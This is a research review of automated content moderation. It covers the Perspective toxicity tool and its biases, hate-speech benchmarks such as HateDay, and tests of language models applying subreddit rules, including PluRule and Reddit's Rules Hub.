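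Jigsaw's Vasserman acknowledged this risk in the interview with Tech Brew, warning that filtering is easy to overdo. Toxic text often mentions identities that people are harassed for, so removing too much of it can lead a model to treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word. She said that Jigsaw had added harmless sentences containing such words to Perspective's own training data and published the results of its bias tests. The added sentences should help with identity terms, but not necessarily with dialect.

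It's unclear how much damage the loop has done. Hartmann and colleagues say their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their survey, and they didn't measure how errors build up from one stage to the next. The loop also isn't complete everywhere, since many developers filter their data in other ways and have people read some of the output.

### From HateCheck to a day on Twitter

Benchmarks with sound labels can also mislead if their texts are unlike what people post. Röttger and co-authors introduced HateCheck in 2021 because a single overall score doesn't show what a hate speech detector gets wrong. HateCheck is a set of functional tests, each using a group of short examples to check one ability. One test might check whether a detector can tell a slur used as an attack from the same slur used among friends. Hartmann and colleagues cite HateCheck as part of the evidence that Perspective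 over-flagged reclaimed slurs. Researchers later made similar tests for Hindi and for hate expressed with emoji.

Such tests are good for finding particular weaknesses, but passing them doesn't mean that a detector will work on a real platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 240,000 tweets from 21 September 2022, drawing 20,000 at random from each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators followed detailed guidelines to label every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4%. On average, only 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

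The researchers measured performance by average precision. A detector ranks the tweets from most to least likely to be hateful, and average precision summarises how high the hateful ones rank, with 100% meaning they all come first. Across models, languages and countries, it averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of this drop occurs because hate is much rarer in the random tweets than in HateCheck and the academic datasets. A detector that ranks tweets at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets, here 0.7%, so 9.4% is far better than guessing. Still, the random tweets are closer to what a platform has to deal with. The best detector could not get both precision and recall above 50% in any language or country.

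The table compares the average precision of Perspective's "identity attack" score with that of the best openly available hate speech model the researchers found for each place or language.

| Language or country | Perspective on academic datasets | Perspective on random tweets | Best open hate speech model on random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 16.0% |
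| German | 53.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 11.6% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| India | 61.9% | 42.9% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 44.1% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

Many of the wrongly flagged tweets were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and made up about a third of the 50 tweets that the best detectors ranked highest. Other wrongly flagged tweets quoted hate speech to object to it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the earlier tweet.

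Detectors often missed political hate, which academic datasets seldom cover. It accounted for 66% of the hateful tweets in German, and the researchers give "Greens are vermin" as an example. Many definitions of hate speech don't protect political parties, and not flagging this tweet is correct under those definitions. Some of the misses are therefore disagreements about the definition. Definitions may also help explain the Nigerian result. The open model did much better than Perspective on those tweets, and Tonneau and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training labels partly shared a definition and instructions with *HateDay*. Across the 12 samples, performance was better where the hate in academic datasets targeted the same groups as the hate on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of training data made no clear difference.

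The detectors could still help human moderators. If moderators reviewed the 10% of tweets that the best model ranked highest, they would find 70–90% of the hate in most of the samples, but for English alone they would have to read 5.1 million tweets a day. If they reviewed the top 1%, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most samples.

These results cover one day on one platform, and some samples contained very few hateful tweets (only 31 from Kenya). The two general-purpose language models mostly did worse than Perspective, but they were small models from 2024 and the researchers tried only one prompt, so this is poor evidence about the language models of 2026.

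### What Perspective did well

Jigsaw built Perspective to detect toxicity, yet in *HateDay* it outperformed open models designed for hate speech in nearly every language, which is one of the best arguments in its favour. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to Jigsaw's emphasis on performance in real use, whereas academic teams often optimise for a particular dataset. A forum choosing a free tool in 2022 could reasonably have chosen Perspective.

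Jigsaw also published more than most companies do, including training data, papers about its models, and documents describing their performance and limits. It published its early failure on "I am a gay man" and later ran a public competition to reduce this kind of bias. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the volume of criticism doesn't show that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, whose failures nobody can inspect.

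In its documentation, Jigsaw still disclosed too little about who the annotators were and how they worked for outsiders to find out why Perspective over-flagged a dialect. The cause could have been the annotators' backgrounds, their instructions, or the comments they saw, and each would need a different remedy.

Researchers who used Jigsaw's toxicity score deserve a fair share of the blame. Some used it to measure incivility in Congress, though Jigsaw didn't claim it could do that. The tool was free, covered 18 languages and returned a score in a tenth of a second, and each paper that used it made it easier to justify using it in the next one.

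### What replaces it?

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to its toxicity tool in February 2026 and does not directly help users move to another service. Its notice says AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen. Some forums have already switched. According to a reply in the support thread for Discourse's plugin, customers now use a feature based on language models, which they can adapt to their own community.

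Researchers need to compare new results with old ones, so Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks through Perspective between May and August 2026. They released scores for 5.9 million texts, including texts from RealToxicityPrompts, HateCheck, HateDay and Civil Comments. Each record has six scores and the time of the query, which is the closest thing to a version number available for Perspective. The archive contains identifiers instead of texts, so users have to fetch the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available.

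The archive lets researchers run a new tool on the same texts and see where its results differ from Perspective's. It can't score new texts or recreate the 2020 model. A model trained on the archived scores to imitate Perspective would also reproduce its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison, and using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

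They also list ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A fixed, citable version of every model, dataset and metric |
| Validity | A statement of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Information about who is speaking, who the target is and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how much people agree |
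| Multilinguality | Separate test results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, separate from vendors and from the systems it grades |
| Transparency | Open model weights, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | Definitions written with affected communities, with their disagreements on record |
| Accountability | Continuous independent audits and published corrections |
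| Sustainability | Several funders, so that no single one can end the service |

Hartmann and colleagues find that no available classifier meets the requirements of both reproducibility and validity. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's construct of toxicity and covers only seven languages, and its developers warn that it treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but the company can change the model without changing its name, as Jigsaw did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma fall short because their definitions depend on the user's prompt.

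This last verdict seems a little harsh. Anyone can download and keep a particular version of an open model and publish the prompt, which makes the result reproducible. The prompt may still define something that isn't worth measuring, but readers can see the definition and disagree with it.

The governance requirements are harder to meet. Hartmann and colleagues point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed over to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it, as a model of what Jigsaw could have done. They ask Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, and call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group. They don't estimate the cost, and they acknowledge that research grants are too short to maintain a tool that needs new validation whenever language changes. The requirements can also conflict, because a tool that accounts for who is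 speaking to whom needs personal data, often about people already at risk from abuse.

The list's contextuality requirement covers the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but it omits the community's rules, which matter for moderation. A tool could meet all ten requirements and still give an insult the same score in r/RoastMe and r/santamonica if the people and the preceding messages were the same.

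## Can a language model moderate if it is given the community's rules?

Moderation software can include a forum's rules in the prompt, the text it gives a language model, and ask whether a comment breaks any of them. The forum's rules then define a violation at the time of use. A toxicity model doesn't receive those rules and instead relies on a definition learned from labels that annotators produced years earlier.

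Giving a language model the community's rules solves part of the problem. In the largest test so far, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified the right rule for about 43% of violations, including many that no toxicity model is designed to detect. It also flagged more than a quarter of the comments that moderators had left alone.

### How the method works

Suppose a birdwatching forum forbids members to reveal where birds are nesting, because visitors disturb them. Someone writes, "Lovely pair of barn owls in the old mill by the canal. Go at dusk!" A toxicity model should score this close to zero, and a keyword filter for "nest" would miss it too. A language model with the rule in its prompt can infer that the owls probably have a nest in the mill.

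The prompt usually contains a description of the forum, the full text of the rules, the comment, and sometimes the discussion above it. The model answers with the number of the rule the comment breaks, or with "none". If the moderators later forbid AI-generated bird photos, they add a sentence to the prompt.

The software can ask about all the rules at once or about each one separately, as Cao and colleagues did with r/AskHistorians. Separate questions let the model report several violations in one comment, and moderators can switch off the rules it handles badly. But wrong flags accumulate. If a forum has seven rules, and the model wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments under each of them, independently of the others, then

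share of acceptable comments that pass = 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

so about 30% of acceptable comments would get a flag for something. The real figure would probably be lower, because mistakes on different rules tend to fall on the same comments.

The results also depend on the wording of the prompt, a weakness that Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note in earlier research on this approach. Moderators write rules for people who already know the forum. r/RoastMe forbids "bullying", and its regulars understand that this doesn't cover "You have a face for podcasts". A model that takes the word in its ordinary sense might remove many comments that the community allows.

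Some norms can't go into the prompt because nobody has written them down. A model that applied every written rule perfectly would still miss removals based on Reddit's many unwritten norms, unless somebody described them to it.

### The tests of 2024

*LLM-Mod* (2024) tested a language model on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model passed 92.3% of the posts that followed the rules but caught only 43.1% of the violations. It did better on violations that a keyword could identify than on more complicated ones.

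If 100 of a forum's 1,000 posts broke a rule, a model with these error rates would catch about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 69 posts that broke no rule. Its precision would be 43/112, or 0.38. Moderators would still have to find the other 57 violations.

Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits, one subreddit at a time, and found a median accuracy of 64% and a median precision of 83%. Mazzoni and Failla describe the findings of such studies as useful but uneven across rules and communities. Much stronger models have since replaced those used in 2024, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

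### How PluRule was built

Kachwala and colleagues published a far larger test, PluRule, in May 2026. It contains 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits and covers nine languages, though most of the subreddits are in English.

The researchers started with an archive of about 15 billion Reddit comments and picked out about 10 million that moderators had written in reply to other people's comments. They downloaded the subreddits' rules from Reddit in November 2025. After they excluded adult communities and those with fewer than two rules, they had about 9 million moderator comments and 131,400 rules.

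The researchers then had to work out which rule each moderator meant. A moderator might write "Rule 3 – No personal attacks", but rule 3 may have become rule 5 since then, so they compared the wording instead of the number. Software turned each moderator comment and each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two lists were. A similarity above 0.79 counted as a match, but the researchers discarded the comment as ambiguous if more than one of the subreddit's rules scored above 0.75. For example, a comment that scored 0.82 for the spam rule and 0.60 for the others would count as a spam removal, but one that scored 0.82 for spam and 0.77 for relevance would be discarded.

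The researchers tried to pair each violation with a comment under the same post that no moderator had acted on. They preferred comments that shared as much of the conversation as possible with the violation and had few upvotes. They also needed the complete discussion, so they dropped threads with deleted or removed content, which left 16,289 pairs.

In the last step, another language model read each moderator comment with its matched rule. It kept the pair only if the moderator was saying that someone had broken the rule, not merely discussing it. It kept about 82% of the pairs.

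Three of the researchers checked the software's labels by reading 100 moderator comments and choosing the rule each one referred to. All three agreed on 85, and they settled the rest by majority or by looking again. The software's label was correct for 96 of the 100, which is good evidence that the labels match what moderators said. The check doesn't show how well people would do at the model's task, because the researchers read the moderator's explanation, which the model isn't given.

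### What the models scored

The researchers tested models on 2,834 of the pairs, including at least one from every subreddit. They gave each model one comment at a time, along with the subreddit's description and all its rules. The model had to choose the violated rule or "No rules broken". Half the comments were violations, so always answering "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

The table gives the results when the models were also given the discussion, the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and any images. Qwen3-VL is a family of openly available models, and its "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before answering.

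| Model | Violations with the right rule named | Compliant comments passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 42.6% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 41.7% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B Instruct | 31.6% | 72.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B Thinking | 40.3% | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Instruct | 29.9% | 69.6% | 49.8% |
| Always "No rules broken" | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

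Context helped GPT-5.2 only a little. With high reasoning, it scored 55.0% when given only the comment and the rules, and at most 57.7% when given more context, before the researchers added images. The test's design may partly explain the small gain. Both comments in a pair come from much the same conversation, so a heated thread doesn't help identify which one broke a rule. Context can help only by changing how the model interprets the comment itself.

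The smallest Thinking model gained more, rising from 37.4% to 45.0%. When it was given only the comment and a list of rules, it flagged about half of the compliant comments. It flagged comments less often when it was also given the rest of the conversation.

GPT-5.2's accuracy varied widely with the kind of rule. It reached 69% for civility and 63% for self-promotion, but 47% for rules that require evidence, 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort. These figures average the violating and the compliant comment in each pair. If the model passed compliant comments about as often for every kind of rule (73% of the time), the share of violations for which it named the right rule would be roughly

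civility: 2 × 69 − 73 = 65%

low effort: 2 × 43 − 73 = 13%

The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, but it gives an idea of how large the difference could be. GPT-5.2 was probably close to useless on low-effort comments.

Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models do well on universal rules and badly on rules that need local knowledge. This explanation fits the rules on civility and self-promotion, which are by far the most widespread in their data. Across all kinds of rules, though, the correlation between how widespread a rule was and how accurately a model applied it was weak, between 0.11 and 0.40, and statistically significant for only one model. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern may be that an insult is visible in the comment itself, whereas a model can't tell from the text of a one-line joke whether a particular subreddit regards it as low effort.

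### "You must work for Dell"

GPT-5.2 got the r/santamonica comment about the hotel wrong. It chose the rule about respecting other users instead of the rule against calling people paid shills. In its reasoning, it cited the words "right wing a-hole" as a personal attack.

The respect rule protects users of the subreddit, who are supposed to disagree "without personal attacks". But the commenter aimed the rude words at Dell, who was not in the conversation. GPT-5.2 was given the shill rule and still reacted to the rudest words in the comment, much as a toxicity model would.

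The mistake would have done little harm, because a moderator who found the comment in the queue under the wrong rule could have corrected the label in a few seconds. Calling somebody a shill is also arguably disrespectful, so the comment may have broken both rules, but the multiple-choice format accepts only one answer.

PluRule scores this answer no higher than "No rules broken", so GPT-5.2 would have brought at least 43% of violations to a moderator's attention. The true share could be much higher, since many comments that break one rule come close to breaking another.

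### Is 58% a bad score?

Kachwala and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as barely better than the program that always answers "No rules broken", which is true of its accuracy. But that program is worthless to a moderator because it never catches a violation, so random guessing is a more informative comparison. The subreddits whose rules the researchers collected had 7.5 rules on average, which means a random choice among the rules and "No rules broken" would name the right rule about 12% of the time. GPT-5.2 named the right rule more than three times as often.

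The researchers also calculated a score that gives violations twice the weight of compliant comments. For GPT-5.2 it is

(2 × 42.6 + 72.7) / 3 ≈ 52.6%

They present this as a worse result because it is lower than 57.6%. But the same formula lowers the score of the program that never flags anything from 50% to 33.3%, so GPT-5.2's lead over it grows from about 8 points to about 19. Even the 30B Thinking model, which is slightly behind the program on ordinary accuracy, would be 13 points ahead.

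The wrong flags are a more serious problem. Suppose a forum gets 10,000 comments, of which 200 break a rule. A model that wrongly flags 27.3% of the rest would flag about 2,675 acceptable comments. Even if it also caught all 200 violations, only about 7% of its flags would be right, and a volunteer would soon stop reading them. The model would probably do better on a real forum, because the researchers deliberately chose compliant comments that resembled the violations, and an ordinary thank-you should be easier to pass. Nobody knows how much easier, so PluRule can't be used to calculate a model's precision on a real forum.

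Some of the model's errors may really be errors in the labels. A comment counts as compliant if no moderator acted on it, but moderators miss most violations, by the estimate of Park, Seering and Bernstein. The researchers' preference for comments with few upvotes may have made this worse, since people tend to downvote rule-breakers. If a share *u* of the "compliant" comments actually broke a rule, and the other labels were correct, a perfect model would score

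accuracy = (1 + (1 − *u*)) / 2 = 1 − *u*/2

If 10% of the supposedly compliant comments were actually violations, a perfect model would score 95%. For a perfect model to score only 58%, 84% of those comments would have to be violations, which isn't plausible. Missed violations can explain a few points of the shortfall but not most of it.

A similar problem arises because the comments date from before March 2023 and the rules from November 2025. If a subreddit banned jokes about its moderators in 2024, a joke from 2021 was acceptable when its author posted it, but the model is given the ban and may apply it. PluRule would then count a correct reading of the rules as a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that some of their matches may be anachronistic but don't estimate how many.

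The selection of violations probably made the test harder as well. Like NormVio, PluRule contains only cases that a moderator explained in public, so it probably over-represents milder offences. A model would presumably recognise a string of slurs more easily than a slightly off-topic question, so it might score higher on everything that moderators remove than it does on PluRule.

The experiment's most important omission is a human score. Experienced moderators of the same subreddit often disagree with each other, so 100% is not a realistic target. A stranger given the same rules and thread might do much worse than a moderator, and perhaps no better than GPT-5.2. If so, the model's errors would come from what the rules leave out, and a more capable model with the same prompt would have little room to improve. If strangers scored 85%, the problem would be that the model misreads the rules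 or the thread. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that current models can't adapt to diverse standards, but their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Results since PluRule

Mazzoni and Failla ran PluRule's test set again in October 2026 with two newer systems, Jev and Laya. Like a language model, these take rules and comments as text, but they return a choice with a probability instead of writing an answer. Five pairs were no longer retrievable, which makes little difference in a set of this size.

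The table compares Jev with GPT-5.2, using the results from when GPT-5.2 was given the comment without the discussion. In some runs, Jev also received the five most similar comments from the same subreddit, with the moderators' decisions on them.

| System and information | Violations with the right rule named | Compliant comments passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all written rules | 40.9% | 69.2% | 55.0% |
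| Jev, all written rules | 35.3% | 61.4% | 48.4% |
| Jev, all written rules and past decisions | 43.9% | 63.2% | 53.6% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 26.5% | 90.0% | 58.3% |

With the written rules alone, Jev did worse than GPT-5.2 on every measure. Jev was most accurate without the written rules, when it could choose only among rules that appeared in the past decisions. Its accuracy was then slightly higher than GPT-5.2's best, but only because it answered "No rules broken" far more often. It named the right rule for only about a quarter of the violations and caught fewer of them than any other version, so accuracy alone is a poor guide for a forum choosing moderation software.

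Laya was much weaker. Given all the written rules, it named the right one for 3.9% of violations.

If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, people can review the cases it is likely to get wrong. With the rules and the past decisions, Jev reported a confidence of at least 0.8 on 41% of the comments. It judged 67.6% of these correctly, compared with 53.6% overall. The confidence scores would help moderators decide which flags to read first, but if a forum let Jev act alone on these comments, about a third of its decisions would still be wrong.

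The researchers also gave both systems the written rules from *HateModerate*, a test based on Facebook's 41 hate speech guidelines. Having the rules evidently doesn't stop a system from over-applying them. Jev flagged 98.2% of the hateful sentences but named the right guideline for only 27.6% of them. Its yes-or-no accuracy was 71.2%, which implies that it passed only about a third of the non-hateful sentences. Laya flagged all the hateful sentences and nearly all the others. The non-hateful examples in *HateModerate* are deliberately close to the line, but removing two-thirds of them would still be unacceptable for a human reviewer.

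Nobody seems to have tested the strongest general-purpose models released during 2026 on PluRule. GPT-5.2, which scored 58% with one prompt, is no longer among the leading models. A newer model might do considerably better, at least on rules whose text contains enough information to decide the case.

### Classifiers that read a policy

Some developers have trained models specifically to compare a text with a written policy. Mazzoni and Failla explain that Meta's Llama Guard, from 2023, screens both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies. Google's ShieldGemma, from 2024, gives the probability that a text violates a guideline.

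OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. A developer writes the policy, and the model writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. If it wrongly flags a comment, a moderator can read the reasoning to see which sentence of the policy it misapplied, and rewrite that sentence. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every post takes time and computing power.

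All three are openly available, so a forum could run one on its own computers. Their developers focused on general harms, such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous advice, and good performance on those is weak evidence that a model can apply a rule about paid shills or nest locations. A model trained to recognise harm may also have trouble with a rule that forbids something harmless or allows something harsh. PluRule would be well suited to testing this.

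### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit began offering its own version of the method more widely in August 2026. Its existing tool, Automod, looks for words, phrases and patterns that moderators have listed. The new tool, Rules Hub, uses large language models to judge whether a post or comment matches the "intent" of a subreddit's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*).

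Moderators keep a good deal of control. They write the rules and choose which ones the software should enforce. According to Reddit, as quoted by Social Media Today, they also "decide what happens when a rule is triggered". The software can send the comment to the moderators' queue, filter it, or remove it. Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and afterwards read logs of why the software acted.

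With error rates like those in PluRule, it matters a great deal whether a model flags comments for the moderators' queue or removes them automatically. A moderator can dismiss a wrong flag in a few seconds, but a wrong removal takes down a member's comment, perhaps before anyone on the team has read it. A newcomer who loses a good first post this way may not write a second.

Reddit controls the rest, including the model and the kinds of rules it can enforce. In a September announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), Reddit said that improvements to the model would let Rules Hub handle some rules it couldn't support before, and that some rules that had been off might be turned on. It promised to contact the affected communities first. Reddit didn't say which kinds of rules the software still can't handle. That would be useful to know, given how badly GPT-5.2 did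 on low effort and relevance.

The rollout has been cautious:

- Reddit tested Rules Hub for several months with moderators from more than 700 communities.
- In August 2026 it opened the tool to newly created subreddits, starting with those created on or after 5 July.
- From 9 September it added subreddits that had never set up Automod, and moderators who had signed up for early access.
- It plans a wider release later in 2026.

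New subreddits are a sensible place to start because they have no elaborate filters to break. They are also an easy test, since they have few members and little history, and so fewer unwritten habits for the software to miss. According to Horne, Reddit says Rules Hub isn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities.

Reddit intends Rules Hub and two other tools to take over enforcement from Automod. The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026) reports that the company won't change existing enforcement until it has tested the replacements with moderators. According to announcements that Releasebot reproduces, developers of independent bots have to move them to Reddit's own platform, and the remaining public access to Reddit's data interface ends in March 2027. A subreddit that dislikes Reddit's model will therefore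 probably find it harder to connect a different one.

Reddit doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures for Rules Hub. In July 2026 it reported that its automated systems had cut wrongful removals by more than 40%, but this figure was for enforcing platform policy on hate and violence. Reddit also didn't say how many wrongful removals there had been before the cut.

Moderators could test the software themselves by previewing a rule on 100 old comments they removed under that rule and 100 they read and approved. If the software flags 80 of the removed comments and 3 of the approved ones, they might trust it to fill the queue. If it also flags 80 of the removed comments but 27 of the approved ones, they would do better to leave that rule to people, or to write the rule more clearly and try again.

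## Can models learn from a community's own decisions?

Researchers can use a community's past decisions to train a model as well as to test one. The model learns from comments that moderators removed, as examples of violations, and comments they left up, as examples of acceptable behaviour. Nobody has to define toxicity or hire annotators, and the examples reflect unwritten norms as well as written rules.

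Models trained on a community's own moderation decisions match its moderators better than the larger general-purpose models of 2024 did when given a subreddit's rules. But the decisions used as labels have faults, which limit how high any model can score.

### Training on removals

*Crossmod* (2019) turned this idea into a working tool. Its developers interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits, then trained a group of classifiers on a large number of past removals from many communities. In a simulation using conversations from two large subreddits, Crossmod was 86% accurate, and moderators said they would remove 95.3% of the comments it flagged. The second figure is especially useful because it doesn't depend on whether a moderator had already seen the comment.

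Later researchers fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further on examples of one task. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models separately for each of 15 popular subreddits. For each subreddit, they took 5,000 removed and 5,000 kept comments from Chandrasekharan and colleagues' 2016–17 archive, trained the models on 8,000 of them, and tested on the other 2,000. They also tested much larger models, including GPT-4o, without fine-tuning them. Every model received the comment, the one before it, and the subreddit's rules.

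The best small model, Mistral NeMo, averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It caught 77.7% of the removed comments, while GPT-4o caught 44.7%. Adding a few examples to the large models' prompts didn't close the gap. The small models' average accuracy ranged from 60% in r/AskReddit to 91% in r/changemyview, where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

Half the test comments were removals, which is far from normal. Mistral's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 22% of kept comments. If 5% of a subreddit's comments deserved removal, its precision would be

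(0.777 × 0.05) / (0.777 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16

By the same calculation, GPT-4o's precision would be about 0.15. The small model catches more of the violations, but its flags are hardly more reliable. With either model, about five flags in six would be wrong.

The comparison was also a little unfair to GPT-4o. The researchers downloaded the rules from Reddit years after moderators made the decisions, so some rules may not have existed in 2016. A fine-tuned model can learn to ignore a rule that doesn't fit its examples, but GPT-4o, which wasn't fine-tuned, had no way to identify such rules.

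A forum that keeps its own small model also avoids unannounced model changes. The share of removed comments that GPT-4o caught fell from 55.7% to 44.7% between its May and August 2024 versions.

### Communities with few removals

Zhan and colleagues used 4,000 removed comments to train each model. A forum that removes ten comments a week would need almost eight years to collect that many, so small communities have to use data from other communities.

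A model trained on one community sometimes works surprisingly well on another. Models trained on r/aww (mostly cute animals) and r/nba (basketball) both reached 80% accuracy on r/movies. On r/askscience, the best model from another subreddit reached only 65%. Similarity in size, description or rules barely predicted which model would transfer well, so a new forum can't simply choose the model of the subreddit it most resembles.

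*MoMoE* combines several models instead of choosing one. It trains seven "experts" on one subreddit each and another five on one kind of violation each, such as incivility or low effort. For each new comment, it estimates which experts are most relevant and combines their votes. On 30 subreddits outside the training data, the best community experts scored an F1 of 0.72 and the best violation experts 0.67. GPT-4o scored 0.52, and Detoxify, the toxicity model, 0.38.

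These scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the main test set seems to have been removed content, in which case a program that removed everything would have an F1 of 0.67. Scores for one version of the community experts ranged from 0.45 in r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 in r/Overwatch. The violation experts' scores varied less, but most were about 0.67.

A model can also learn to read rules, which can make it useful in a community whose decisions it wasn't trained on. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) trained models called ModQ on removals from Reddit and Lemmy, a Reddit-like network of independently run communities. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, often with the moderator's reason. The researchers collected 19,016 removed and 21,518 kept comments from 413 Lemmy communities, along with the rules in force when moderators acted. PluRule instead paired old comments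 with rules from 2025.

One version, ModQ-Extract, marks the passage in the rules that applies to a comment. When training it, the researchers shuffled the rules, changed their numbers and sometimes deleted one, so that the model couldn't memorise that "rule 3" usually applies. The other version, ModQ-Select, scores the comment against every rule and picks the highest-scoring one. On Lemmy, ModQ-Select distinguished removed from kept comments with a macro F1 of about 0.87.

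That is much better than GPT-5.2 did on PluRule, but the test was easier. The kept comments were a random sample from the same communities, whereas PluRule's came from the same discussions as the violations. Even a simple word-counting classifier trained separately for each community scored 0.76 on Lemmy. In the ModQ results for kinds of violation, any rule of the right kind counted as correct, so they don't show how often the model found the exact rule.

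The researchers held back 20 communities and 20 rules to test ModQ on unfamiliar ones. ModQ and earlier models all scored lower on these, but ModQ generally still scored higher than the others.

### What do these models learn?

Adding a subreddit's name improved models trained on NormVio, but it wasn't always clear what they had learned from it. To find out what models learn about a community, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Rule Book*, trained one classifier per subreddit on removed and kept comments. During training, they split each comment into two parts at random, scored the parts separately, and added the scores to predict whether moderators had removed the comment. The trained classifier can therefore score a short phrase on its own, from 0 to 1.

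The researchers scored the same phrases with the classifiers for 60 subreddits and put the results in one large table. These are a few of the entries:

| Phrase | r/Games | r/history | r/politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Trump" | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| "Russian" | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| "holy shit" | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| "Tesla" | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

"Russian" scored high in r/politics because people there were accusing each other of being Russian spies. "Trump" scored higher in the subreddits about games and history, where he was presumably off-topic.

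Short phrases contain much of the information needed to predict removals. When the classifiers scored a comment three words at a time and averaged the results, their AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.90 for a model that used the whole comment. ChatGPT's AUC was 0.72 when it was given the subreddit's name and 0.63 when it was also given the official rules.

But a phrase that predicts removal isn't necessarily the reason for it. In r/fantasyfootball, "should I use" scored high as a predictor of removal. The subreddit forbids separate threads about a member's own team, so moderators may have removed such questions because of where people asked them. The data didn't record the thread, so a model trained on that data could flag the same question in a thread meant for it.

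The word "mod" caused a clearer problem. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word. However, half of all the comments in the data were removals. If moderators normally remove 5% of comments, 90% in the balanced data corresponds to odds of

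(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.47

or a removal rate of about 32%. Most comments mentioning "mod" would then stay up, even in a subreddit where the classifier treats the word as nearly decisive.

Some scores may also reflect when the comments were posted. The removed comments came from May 2016 to March 2017, but the kept ones came only from October and November 2016. A game that people discussed mainly in February 2017 would appear mostly in removed comments, regardless of what moderators thought of it. This could partly explain why some game titles scored high in r/Games, though the researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies.

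### Learning from upvotes

Removals show what moderators reject, while upvotes show something about what members like. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict upvotes in 15 subreddits about games, science, advice, politics and questions. Its 75,000 comments date from 2016–17. Half had a vote score in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half were below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier. The researchers also left out comments that moderators had removed.

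The table shows the AUC for language models given different information. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen, which are small, and only prompted the others.

| Model | Comment only | With the subreddit's name and description | With the previous comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
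| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The subreddit's name and description added 0.01 to 0.03, and the previous comment added another 0.05 for the fine-tuned models. ModernBERT, a smaller model trained as a classifier, scored highest, at 0.74. Ranking comments from least to most toxic scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, so lower toxicity did not predict popularity.

The researchers conclude that a model must be trained on a community to recognise what that community values. Their results support training on votes, but are weaker evidence that each community needs a separate model. ModernBERT scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together, only 0.01 below the average for separate models. However, each separate model had about a fifteenth as many training examples.

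With simple prompts, the general-purpose models missed more than 80% of the popular comments. In the 150 GPT-4o errors that the researchers examined, the model often rejected short jokes and casual swearing, and overrated answers that sounded authoritative but were wrong. The basic prompt probably contributed to the misses. It asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, and a model that applied that rate would usually answer no, but half the test comments were in the top 5%. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which tends to lower AUC compared with models that rank comments by probability.

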